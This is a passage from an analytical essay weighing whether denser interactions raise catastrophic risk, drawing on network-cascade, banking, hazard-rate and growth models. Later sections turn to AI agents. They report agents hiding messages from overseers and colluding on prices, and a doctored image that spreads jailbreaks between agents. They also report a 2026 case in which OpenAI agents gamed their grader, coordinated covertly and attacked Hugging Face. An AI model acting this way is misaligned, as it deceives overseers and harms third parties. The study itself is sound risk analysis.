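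Perrow thought that some systems of this kind should not exist if their failure would be catastrophic, and he wanted to abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could divide them into safer, separate units. So someone can accept most of premise 3 and still conclude that a technology should be stopped. The numbered argument instead reaches "manage it" through the claim that nobody can halt the growth, which has nothing to do with how failures spread.

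The theory also covers fewer disasters than one might expect. Perrow does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because in his view those in charge had not tried hard to be safe. Fukushima's operator admitted ignoring warnings of earthquakes and tsunamis. He takes a similar view of the 2008 financial crisis, in which tight coupling let failures cascade, but firms had ignored years of warnings while profits were high. Better-run organisations might have prevented all three without having fewer connections.

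Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was too pessimistic even about accidents that fit his definition. He argued that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail. They agree that redundancy, the addition of backup parts, often does this. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted because a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also make a system safer by removing hazards, simplifying it or loosening its coupling.

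Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as their main example of loose coupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep planes far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Dulac and colleagues concede that loosening a system usually makes it somewhat less efficient or functional. The dispute is therefore partly about how much efficiency or functionality people will give up for safety, which no theory of complexity can settle. Neither side offers a scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so it is hard to predict which systems will have normal accidents.

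### Networks in which density blocks cascades

A disease can spread through one contact, but people make many decisions, such as joining a riot or switching to a new technology, only after a certain share of their acquaintances have. Watts modelled this with a random network whose members all start "off". Each member switches on when the share of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold. Watts switched on one member at random and watched how far the change spread.

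If the threshold is 18 per cent, a member with five neighbours will switch as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A member with six neighbours needs two to switch first, because one in six is about 17 per cent. Each additional neighbour who has not switched makes a member harder to switch.

Large cascades therefore occurred only within a certain range of density. Below an average of about one contact per member, the network was too fragmented for a change to spread far. Above about six, most members had too many stable neighbours for a change in one neighbour to change them. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* also gives this explanation. In a network of 1,000 members, Watts placed the boundaries at averages of 1.05 and 6.14 contacts.

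Near the upper boundary, adding links makes large cascades rarer but bigger. In 1,000 trials there, Watts saw one large cascade, and it spread through the entire network. Someone who had watched only the other 999 shocks would have judged the network safe. A long record without disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety in a dense network of this type. Slightly more density would have removed the danger from single shocks.

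The protection would fail if a fifth of all members switched on at once, because a typical member would then be past the 18 per cent threshold, however many neighbours it had. Cascades were possible over a wider range of conditions when members had different thresholds, because some were then easy to tip. When members had very different numbers of contacts, the network was safer against random shocks but more exposed to an attack on its best-connected members.

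Whether denser connections spread a failure or block it thus depends partly on how the failure passes between members. If a single exposure is enough, as with an infection or a self-copying program, each extra contact is another chance to catch it. If a member's risk of failing depends on the share of its neighbours that have failed, each healthy neighbour offers some protection. Premise 3 is much more plausible for failures that can spread through a single exposure.

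### Banks that share losses

Financial networks add a different mechanism, because connected banks can divide a loss among themselves. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that borrow from one another and invest. Each bank must pay its senior creditors, such as depositors and the tax authorities, before it pays other banks. In a normal year, it has money left after paying the senior creditors. If a loss leaves one bank unable to pay its debts in full, the banks that lent to it receive less and may default in turn.

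"Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks" compares networks in which every bank owes the same total, so only the pattern of debts differs. In a ring, each bank owes everything to one other bank. In a complete network, each bank owes an equal amount to all the others. The effect of the pattern depends on whether the loss exceeds the banks' combined spare money.

Suppose ten banks have 1 unit of spare money each and owe one another large sums. One of them loses 8 units, covers 1 and passes on a shortfall of 7. In the complete network, where each bank owes all the others equally, each of the nine creditors loses about 0.8, which it can cover, so only the first bank defaults. In the ring, where each bank owes only the next, one bank takes the whole shortfall, covers 1 and passes on 6, and seven banks default before the loss is fully covered. But if the initial loss is 12, it exceeds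 the 10 spare units in the system, and all ten banks default in both networks.

| Pattern of debts among ten banks | Defaults after a loss of 8 | Defaults after a loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate complete groups of five | 5 | 5 |

Separate groups do worse than the complete network after the smaller loss, because only five banks share it. They do better after the larger loss, because the other five banks have no exposure to it. The failed bank's senior creditors then absorb part of the damage, so that part doesn't spread to the rest of the network. A regulator choosing between these patterns would need to know how large future losses will be, and nobody knows that with much confidence.

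Acemoglu and colleagues also found that larger debts between banks make the system more fragile, whatever the pattern of the links. This fits May's condition, in which the strength of connections also matters. When several banks take losses at once, the network can absorb only a smaller loss at each one. In the example, if two banks are hit at once, the danger begins when each loses more than 5 units instead of 10.

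Uniformity can therefore be dangerous even when it adds no links. If many banks hold the same bad investment, or many computers run software with the same flaw, one cause can produce many shocks at once. This is consistent with Watts's finding that mixed thresholds made his networks more vulnerable. Similar thresholds leave fewer members that a small shock can easily tip, but a shared weakness makes a large initial shock more likely.

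The bank model depends on losses that can be divided. If ten creditors share a loss of 10, each loses 1. A disease is not divided among the people who catch it. Harmful information is similar, since a stolen password or a malicious program can reach each new recipient intact. The protection that dense links give against small financial losses therefore probably does not extend to many of the failures that spread through computer networks.

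### The version of premise 3 that survives

More connections make large failures more likely when the links are strong, when failures spread faster than people can respond, when many parts share a weakness, or when shocks exceed the system's spare capacity. But risk does not always rise with interaction density. Denser networks stopped cascades in Watts's model and absorbed small losses in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

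Defenders of the numbered argument could reply that these conditions tend to arrive together. Helbing lists larger systems, thinner safety margins, denser networks and rapid innovation as trends that together push societies towards instability. Heylighen's account of friction suggests a possible common cause, the pursuit of efficiency, which makes links faster and stronger and also removes slack. If so, density can be a rough indicator of risk even where it isn't the cause.

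This is a claim about history, however, and the models cannot establish it. Air traffic control and ecosystems separated into groups both combine many interactions with weak or limited coupling. They also matter for premise 4, because even if nobody can stop the number of interactions from growing, people may still be able to change how strong the links are, how fast failures travel and how much spare capacity remains. Helbing himself calls for redesigning networks, which would make little sense if density alone determined the outcome.

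How close real systems are to a dangerous threshold is much less certain. Watts noted in 2002 that there were too few data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems behave like his sparse networks and which like his dense ones. The difference matters for policy because small and medium-sized cascades give some warning of larger ones in the sparse networks, while in the dense ones the first serious cascade may involve almost the whole network.

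## Whether more interactions mean more total risk over time

Cascade models concern what happens after something has gone wrong, and the answer depends on how a network is arranged. The sheer volume of interactions could matter even if the arrangement never changed, because every interaction is another occasion for something to go wrong. If n is the number of interactions in a year and p is the chance that any one of them starts a catastrophe, then as long as p is tiny the yearly hazard rate is roughly

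h = n × p.

If there are a trillion interactions a year (n) and each has a one in a thousand trillion chance of starting a catastrophe (p), the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. The volume of interactions affects only n. Strong coupling and thin safety margins raise p, because p includes the chance that a small failure spreads.

If n grows at a rate g and p falls at a rate d, the hazard is h₀e^((g − d)t), where h₀ is its starting value. It rises only when g is greater than d. If the relevant interactions grew by 23 per cent a year, as international bandwidth has, p would have to fall by about 19 per cent a year to keep the hazard constant. Nobody has measured either rate for catastrophes. Total traffic is a poor guide to g because n should count only interactions that could start a catastrophe.

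### Three paths from the same hazard

Hazards add up over time. The cumulative hazard, H, is the area under the curve of the hazard over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan sets out the standard formula for converting H into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11 per cent.

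The table applies this conversion to three hazards that all start at 0.1 per cent a year.

| Path of the hazard | Catastrophe within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5 years | 20% | 99.9% | virtually certain |
| Stays constant | 2.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Halves every 5 years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

After ten years, the cumulative probability is about 2 per cent on the doubling path and 1 per cent on the constant one, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help to distinguish them. On the halving path, half of the total risk falls in the first five years, and the total never exceeds about 0.7 per cent, however long civilisation lasts.

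If the hazard stays constant at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent after about 690 years and keeps climbing towards certainty. The same can happen if the hazard falls too slowly. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, halving between year 100 and year 200 and again by year 400, the sum of the yearly hazards still grows without limit, so the chance of catastrophe approaches certainty.

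Managing AI well enough to hold the hazard at today's level only delays a catastrophe, and so does halting development while leaving existing weapons, pathogens and AI systems in place. The delay may still be well worthwhile, because over fifty years the gap between a doubling hazard and a constant one is far larger than the gap between a constant hazard and a halving one.

How much a pause achieves depends on the source of the danger. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability is in the world, while step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

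### Turchin's dangerous decade

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (2018), Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, worked out what happens if the hazard rises exponentially. They count actors instead of interactions. An actor is a person or group with access to a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. With 100 actors, each with a 0.001 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, the total hazard is again 0.1 per cent. If the hazard stays at that level, the probability of a catastrophe reaches 10 per cent in about a century and 95 per cent in about 3,000 years.

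They then assume that technology gets cheaper, so the number of actors grows exponentially. They estimate that halving the price of a device roughly triples the number of people who can afford it, because wealth is so unevenly spread. In their main example, which starts with a single actor, the cumulative probability rises from 1.4 per cent to 98.7 per cent in five doublings of technological capability. At two years per doubling, nearly all the risk falls within one "dangerous decade", which they thought could begin in the 2020s.

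They call this growth "at least double exponential". The description best fits the chance of survival, e^(−H), because H itself grows exponentially. While the probability of catastrophe is still small, it grows at about the same rate as H, so the early years look harmless.

The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' queries, and its arithmetic overstates how fast the risk jumps. The formula multiplies the current number of actors by the whole time elapsed, as if all of them had been present from the start. It also has their number grow by a factor of about 2.7 every two years instead of doubling. If the number doubles every two years and the hazard is added up year by year, the risk takes eight doublings, or about 16 years, to rise from 1.5 to 98 per cent.

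That is still abrupt, and the same thing happens with any hazard that doubles steadily from a low level. Going from 1 per cent to 95 per cent takes about eight doublings, or forty years if each takes five years. Dividing the starting hazard by ten delays this by only a little over three doublings. Shovelain and Turchin make a similar point about their own curve, and it is the most useful result in the draft. If the hazard keeps doubling, its starting level hardly matters, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether g stays above d.

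In another version, each actor also becomes more dangerous, and the probability rises from 2 per cent to near certainty in less than a year. But that formula puts the chance that a single actor causes a catastrophe above 100 per cent before the end of the third year. The draft includes a query about whether to prevent this, and the result deserves little weight until the formula is fixed.

Shovelain and Turchin also describe how the process might limit itself. Smaller catastrophes are likelier than larger ones, by a factor of two or three in an estimate they cite, so one of them might halt technological progress before anyone could cause human extinction. This is hardly reassuring, since civilisation might not recover from the smaller catastrophe. The limit could also fail if the number of actors grew very quickly, because many smaller catastrophes could then happen at once and together amount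 to a global one.

Work on Shovelain and Turchin's draft stopped in 2018. In a later note to the online version, Turchin gives more weight to AI and drone warfare than to other dangers, but still believes that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially. The draft lists stopping technological progress among the ways to prevent the catastrophe, along with reducing the number of actors and restricting their access.

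### Whether each actor stays as dangerous

Shovelain and Turchin set d at zero, or below zero in the version where each actor grows more dangerous. But their computer virus analogy suggests that the danger per actor can fall a long way. By their figures, the number of viruses grew a thousandfold in the 1980s, starting from one a year, and by the 2010s about a million pieces of malware appeared every day. If each new program had kept the same chance of causing a global disaster, the hazard would have grown more than 300-million-fold. Computer networks still work, so either that chance fell as defences improved or it was negligible from the start. The danger may be harder to reduce in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.

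Growth in the number of actors is also uncertain. For AI, the draft cites enrolment in machine-learning courses, which it says had grown about tenfold a year since 2015. Enrolment could not keep growing that fast for long, because ten thousand students would become more than the world's population within six years. Taking a course also doesn't give anyone the computing power to build a frontier model. On the other hand, newcomers may be more dangerous on average than existing actors, for example if the first hundred groups are supervised laboratories and the next ten thousand are amateurs.

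In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives reasons for taking the pessimistic assumption seriously. He argues that deeper knowledge gives individuals and small groups more power to do harm as well as good. He thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe cheaply, and that superintelligent AI would lead to their discovery sooner.

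But whether something is such a recipe depends partly on the defences around it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since a working missile shield would have changed the danger of long-range nuclear missiles if it had been invented first. So d depends partly on our choices. Nielsen's worst case is a recipe that no defence works against, and he sees little protection from it except stopping development of the knowledge that leads to it.

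### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation shows that harm can fall for half a century while volume grows. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures deaths per passenger boarding, and *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, reports his results. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977. The rate fell to one in 750,000 over the next decade, then to one in 1.3 million, 2.7 million, 7.9 million and, in 2018–2022, 13.7 million.

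Flying therefore became about 39 times safer per boarding, with the risk falling by about 7 per cent a year. Boardings have multiplied since the 1970s, but by far less than 39 times, so d has exceeded g for decades and fewer people die each year.

Airline deaths vary a good deal from year to year. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, up from 244 in 2024. Longer averages are more informative. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, quoted in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, put the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

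Barnett credits this improvement to extensive training, rigorous regulators, and better technology such as collision-avoidance systems. Countries with weaker safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as the safest group, although their airlines operate in the same global industry. Aviation is therefore a counterexample to any general law that more interactions mean more harm, but it gives no reason to expect d to exceed g where people do not work on safety.

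Barnett's main series also leaves out deaths from the spread of COVID-19 on aircraft, which matter to an argument about interaction density. He and his co-author estimate separately that this spread led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, twelve times the number killed on board in 2025. Airlines had made each flight very safe for the people on it, but flights still gave the virus new routes between passengers and everyone they met afterwards. Counting only local accidents can therefore leave out systemic risk.

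### Learning from a catastrophe that happens once

Aviation gets safer largely because the industry survives its accidents and learns from them. Dozens happen every year, investigators find the causes, and airlines and manufacturers change their procedures and aircraft. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that delayed investigations could hinder further improvement.

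Nobody would be left to investigate a catastrophe that ended civilisation, and people can learn very little from the absence of one. Eighty years without such a catastrophe would have a probability of about 92 per cent if the hazard were 0.1 per cent a year and about 45 per cent if it were 1 per cent. An eighty-year record is therefore too short to distinguish these hazards confidently, let alone to detect a gradual fall in p. People can also look back only on a history in which they survived, so they would see a clean record even if the world were dangerous.

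Smaller failures can partly fill the gap. AI developers already have incidents to study, including the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and nuclear powers have studied false alarms. The lessons apply to large failures to the extent that small and large failures have the same causes. In aviation they often do. For example, a near miss on a runway can have the same cause as an earlier collision. But an AI system capable of escaping human control might fail in ways that no weaker system could. Dense networks like Watts's may also provide few smaller failures to study.

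Deaths from a single plane crash are also limited to the people on board and some on the ground, so a regulator can tolerate a few crashes while learning from them without losing everything. With a self-spreading pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system, the first accident could do more harm than the lessons from all later accidents could prevent.

### Growth that pays for safety

So far g and d have been independent, but economic growth could drive both. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They argue that technology creates dangers and also makes societies rich enough to reduce them.

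Suppose that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that a society has to pass through a range of technologies with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. If the passage takes a century, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed, it takes fifty years and the total risk is 4.9 per cent. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth can bring more danger each year and still be worth it, because there are fewer dangerous years.

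Under this assumption, speeding up the whole path of technology never raises total risk. If later technologies become safe quickly enough, a faster society reaches them sooner. If they do not, catastrophe is certain even at the original speed. If technology stagnates permanently, the hazard stays at a positive level, so catastrophe becomes inevitable even where further progress might have avoided it.

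This gives no reason to expect later technologies to be safe, so they add a planner who weighs consumption against survival. Let A be the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x the fraction that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on dangerous methods. The hazard is

h = kA^α x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly restraint lowers it.

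In a poor society, extra consumption adds a lot to welfare, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, each extra unit of consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying. At some point the planner starts giving up a growing share of consumption, and eventually the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

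The hazard can fall without consumption collapsing only if β is greater than α. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A while keeping consumption the same halves x, which multiplies the hazard by 2 × ¼ = ½. If β is no greater than α, even putting all the gains from new technology into safety would not reduce the hazard.

Long-term survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly as consumption grows, at a rate measured by the parameter γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The planner sacrifices enough consumption to keep the total risk finite only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

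They illustrate the model with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and technology that grows by 2 per cent a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, then falls slowly, eventually by about 0.4 per cent a year, or by half about every 170 years. Even with an ideal planner, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a small additional risk from rushing AI could easily cancel the gain.

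The result also requires every technology that affects risk to speed up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates. Total risk can then go from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival from positive to zero. Speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace would resemble this case more than balanced growth.

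Speed has a different effect when the danger comes from taking new steps. If each step carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, going faster changes only the date of the catastrophe, and stopping is the safest choice. If experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress raises the total risk. The updated paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), allows for both kinds of hazard and concludes that the safest growth rate may have an upper limit but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. According to the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), that rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

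Real governments may not behave like the planner. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's early draft, objects that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. Race dynamics would then prevent the wealth effect from reducing risk. Trammell himself told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that new goods can reverse the link between wealth and willingness to pay for safety. If technology keeps supplying new things to want, extra consumption may keep its value. The 2024 paper concedes that slower progress could be safer if policy fails badly enough and for long enough.

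The simplest version of the growth model leaves out that time spent on safety research can reduce risk. Gan models a company that can move computing power into such research, in a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 per cent over 18 months, a cumulative hazard of 1.39. With all computing power on safety research, the hazard halves every 2.9 months. Suppose the company pauses for 2.9 months while its current model carries a state hazard of 1 per cent a month. The pause adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard but halves the 1.39 still to come, so the chance of losing control falls from 75 to about 51 per cent. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds the 0.03. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan treats that as the central unknown.

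The warning about stagnation also does not count directly against stopping AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean a halt to all technology. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. If only frontier AI were halted, other defences could still improve and incomes could still grow, though probably more slowly if AI would have helped.

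## AI agents as a new source of dense interaction

Premise 3 fits AI agents better than most other kinds of AI, because agents interact with one another and can multiply those interactions much faster than people can. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow, but it has to find and train each additional human worker. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to change as agents take over roles from people. The networks may become much larger because software is easy to copy, faster because agents pass on information and act on it at machine speed, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with more kinds of partner than a specialised program can.

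Agents are also more alike than people are. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of making a particular mistake. The chance that all 100 make it at once is practically zero if the agents are independent, but 1 per cent if the mistake comes from a model they all share. In Watts's networks, healthy neighbours protected a member from failure, but neighbours that run on the same model may fail together. New developers have recently built cheaper models that match the leaders, which may add variety, but overlapping training data would still leave many models with similar flaws.

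### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as when they are sellers in a market.

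To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in only two. Those models had no conflicting habits, so the uniformity that makes agents fail together can also help them cooperate.

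Evidence of conflict between AI agents includes GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In such situations, when one agent starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more.

Collusion has already cost consumers money. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues cite. The effect was largest where there were fewest sellers, which is the reverse of what we would expect from premise 3. A feedback loop can also start with only two participants. In 2011, two simple pricing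 programs on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million.

The choice of model can matter as much as the number of contacts. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, populations of agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by being selfish, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and agents based on Google's Gemini were often below 60 per cent. All three models have since been replaced, so the ranking may no longer hold, but similar patterns of interaction produced very different results.

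More capable models will probably reduce miscoordination, since they communicate better, but Hammond and colleagues warn that they could make conflict and collusion worse. Agents that communicate better can also hide their links from anyone trying to count them. In tests by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed secret messages inside innocent-looking text without detection 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as two copies of one model often would.

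### How errors spread between agents

The best experimental support for premise 3 comes from research on harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent. Gu and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million agents that could read both images and text. A single doctored image made one agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image to others in ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, so, as in Heylighen's example of a computer virus that keeps doubling, defenders of a million agents would have only about twice as long to respond as defenders of a thousand.

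Extra contacts are most dangerous for this kind of failure, because one exposure is enough. The danger also depends on how similar the agents are. Some people are usually immune to a disease, but agents that run on the same model are likely to share the same weakness.

Errors can also build up along a chain in which each agent has only one source. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then checked whether it could still answer ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 per cent of the remaining accuracy at each step. The damage came from the length of the chain, and a denser network could have reduced it by letting later agents consult the original article.

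Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, look for harms that arise from interaction and could not be deduced from a single agent's behaviour. They construct two scenarios, one in an electricity grid that agents help to run and one in social welfare. In the grid, trading agents that behave alike can move together and make prices volatile, but a mixture of different agents can make the market chaotic. Greater variety therefore does not fully remedy shared weaknesses. In the welfare scenario, agents' dealings with people gradually become a social scoring system that nobody set up.

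Such scenarios identify possible mechanisms but cannot show how likely they are. Darius and colleagues also argue that the structure of a risk depends on its domain. They suggest that pandemics and new computer viruses may share a pattern of spread that occurs nowhere else. If so, results from one kind of network do not establish a general law about density. A better test would vary the number of agents and the links between them while keeping the model and task the same.

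### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed case so far of agents combining on a large scale, although it was not a controlled test. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well agents can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed in the intended way, and many agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

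Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work.

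Twelve hundred agents form 719,400 possible pairs, and OpenAI had intended none of those pairs to be in contact. A shared board let each agent reach all the others through a single connection.

Agents spread discoveries through the board. On 11 July one agent found a first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Agents also divided up the work. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

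Some of the research would have been impossible for an agent working alone. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances or end their run, so that the others could learn from the result. If such an experiment ended a lone agent's run, the agent could not use what it found. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

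But links do not explain why the agents wanted the same thing. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scoring program or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. The results suggest that most agents joined because the attack served a goal they already had, though they learned of the opportunity from the board.

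The agents also shared a mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that they had a universal way to cheat within four hours but did not rely on it, because they expected the scoring program to read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so days of joint effort, including the attack, went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist. Agents built on more varied models might have questioned the assumption, but it also spread through the board, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from the shared model.

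A single agent would still have been quite likely to try to cheat, since agents were already looking for shortcuts before they made contact. Individual agents also made the main breakthroughs, so a lone agent might have broken into some part of Hugging Face, though it probably would have been slower and not have got as far.

Running many isolated agents would have been more dangerous than running one. Suppose each agent had a 0.1 per cent chance of both finding a way in and using it. The chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents did so would be about 70 per cent, but on average only about one would get in. Once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can bring in hundreds more, so in this example the links determine how large an attack becomes, although the number of agents mostly determines whether it starts.

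One agent's refusal also matters less when there are many agents. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. If it had been the only agent, its refusal would have prevented the attack, but among hundreds it made almost no difference. Links between agents occasionally helped. One agent that was considering a deceptive email asked the board for consent or a veto, and ethical objections stopped the plan. Other opportunities to veto were of little use. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered.

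Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR could not establish why. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had also produced little of use to the agents. This fits Watts's finding that networks with a few highly connected members are vulnerable to losing them, which may have helped the defenders in this case.

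The investigation has important limits. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. No one reran the tasks without the board. Some of the coordination may have distracted the attacking agents, which had still not found a general way to deceive the scoring program by 13 July. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

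### Dangers that need only one system or one user

Many of the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe concern a single system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this type of danger decisive, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system has reason to take whatever materials it can use, and to remove people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips.

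The argument relies on the claims that a system can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and that many different goals give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Critics dispute both claims, but neither involves other AI systems. If the argument is sound, the danger depends on the system's goals and capabilities, and reducing interaction between ordinary agents would hardly affect it.

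A single user with a dangerous tool, such as a model that helps build a biological weapon, is a similar case. The danger grows with the number of people who have access, even if they never communicate with each other, so Shovelain and Turchin's model of growing numbers of actors fits it better than any model of network density.

A single AI system can do little harm if it cannot reach people, computers or machinery, but one connection to the right place may be enough. Copying makes it unclear how many agents there are. A thousand copies of one model pursuing one goal could count as a dense network of a thousand members or as a single actor in a thousand places. If the copies all behave alike, treating them as a single actor may predict their behaviour better, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes disagreed and got in one another's way.

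Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way from one system, including the general problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They also stress that solving this problem would not be enough, because two agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still conflict if the users' interests clash.

### Damage that builds up, and processes nobody directs

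Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive type with an accumulative one, in which smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions might include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, none of which would be an existential catastrophe by itself. In Bales's closely related polycrisis model, harms make one another worse.

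In the accumulative account, unlike in the simple hazard formula n × p, a disruption that society survives makes the next one more likely to cause a catastrophe, unless people repair the damage in time. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of damage and repairs 10 units a year, and each disruption does 5 units. It can withstand two disruptions a year indefinitely. With three a year, it reaches its limit after 20 years, and with four, after 10. A moderate increase in disruptions or a decline in the ability to repair damage can therefore be disastrous.

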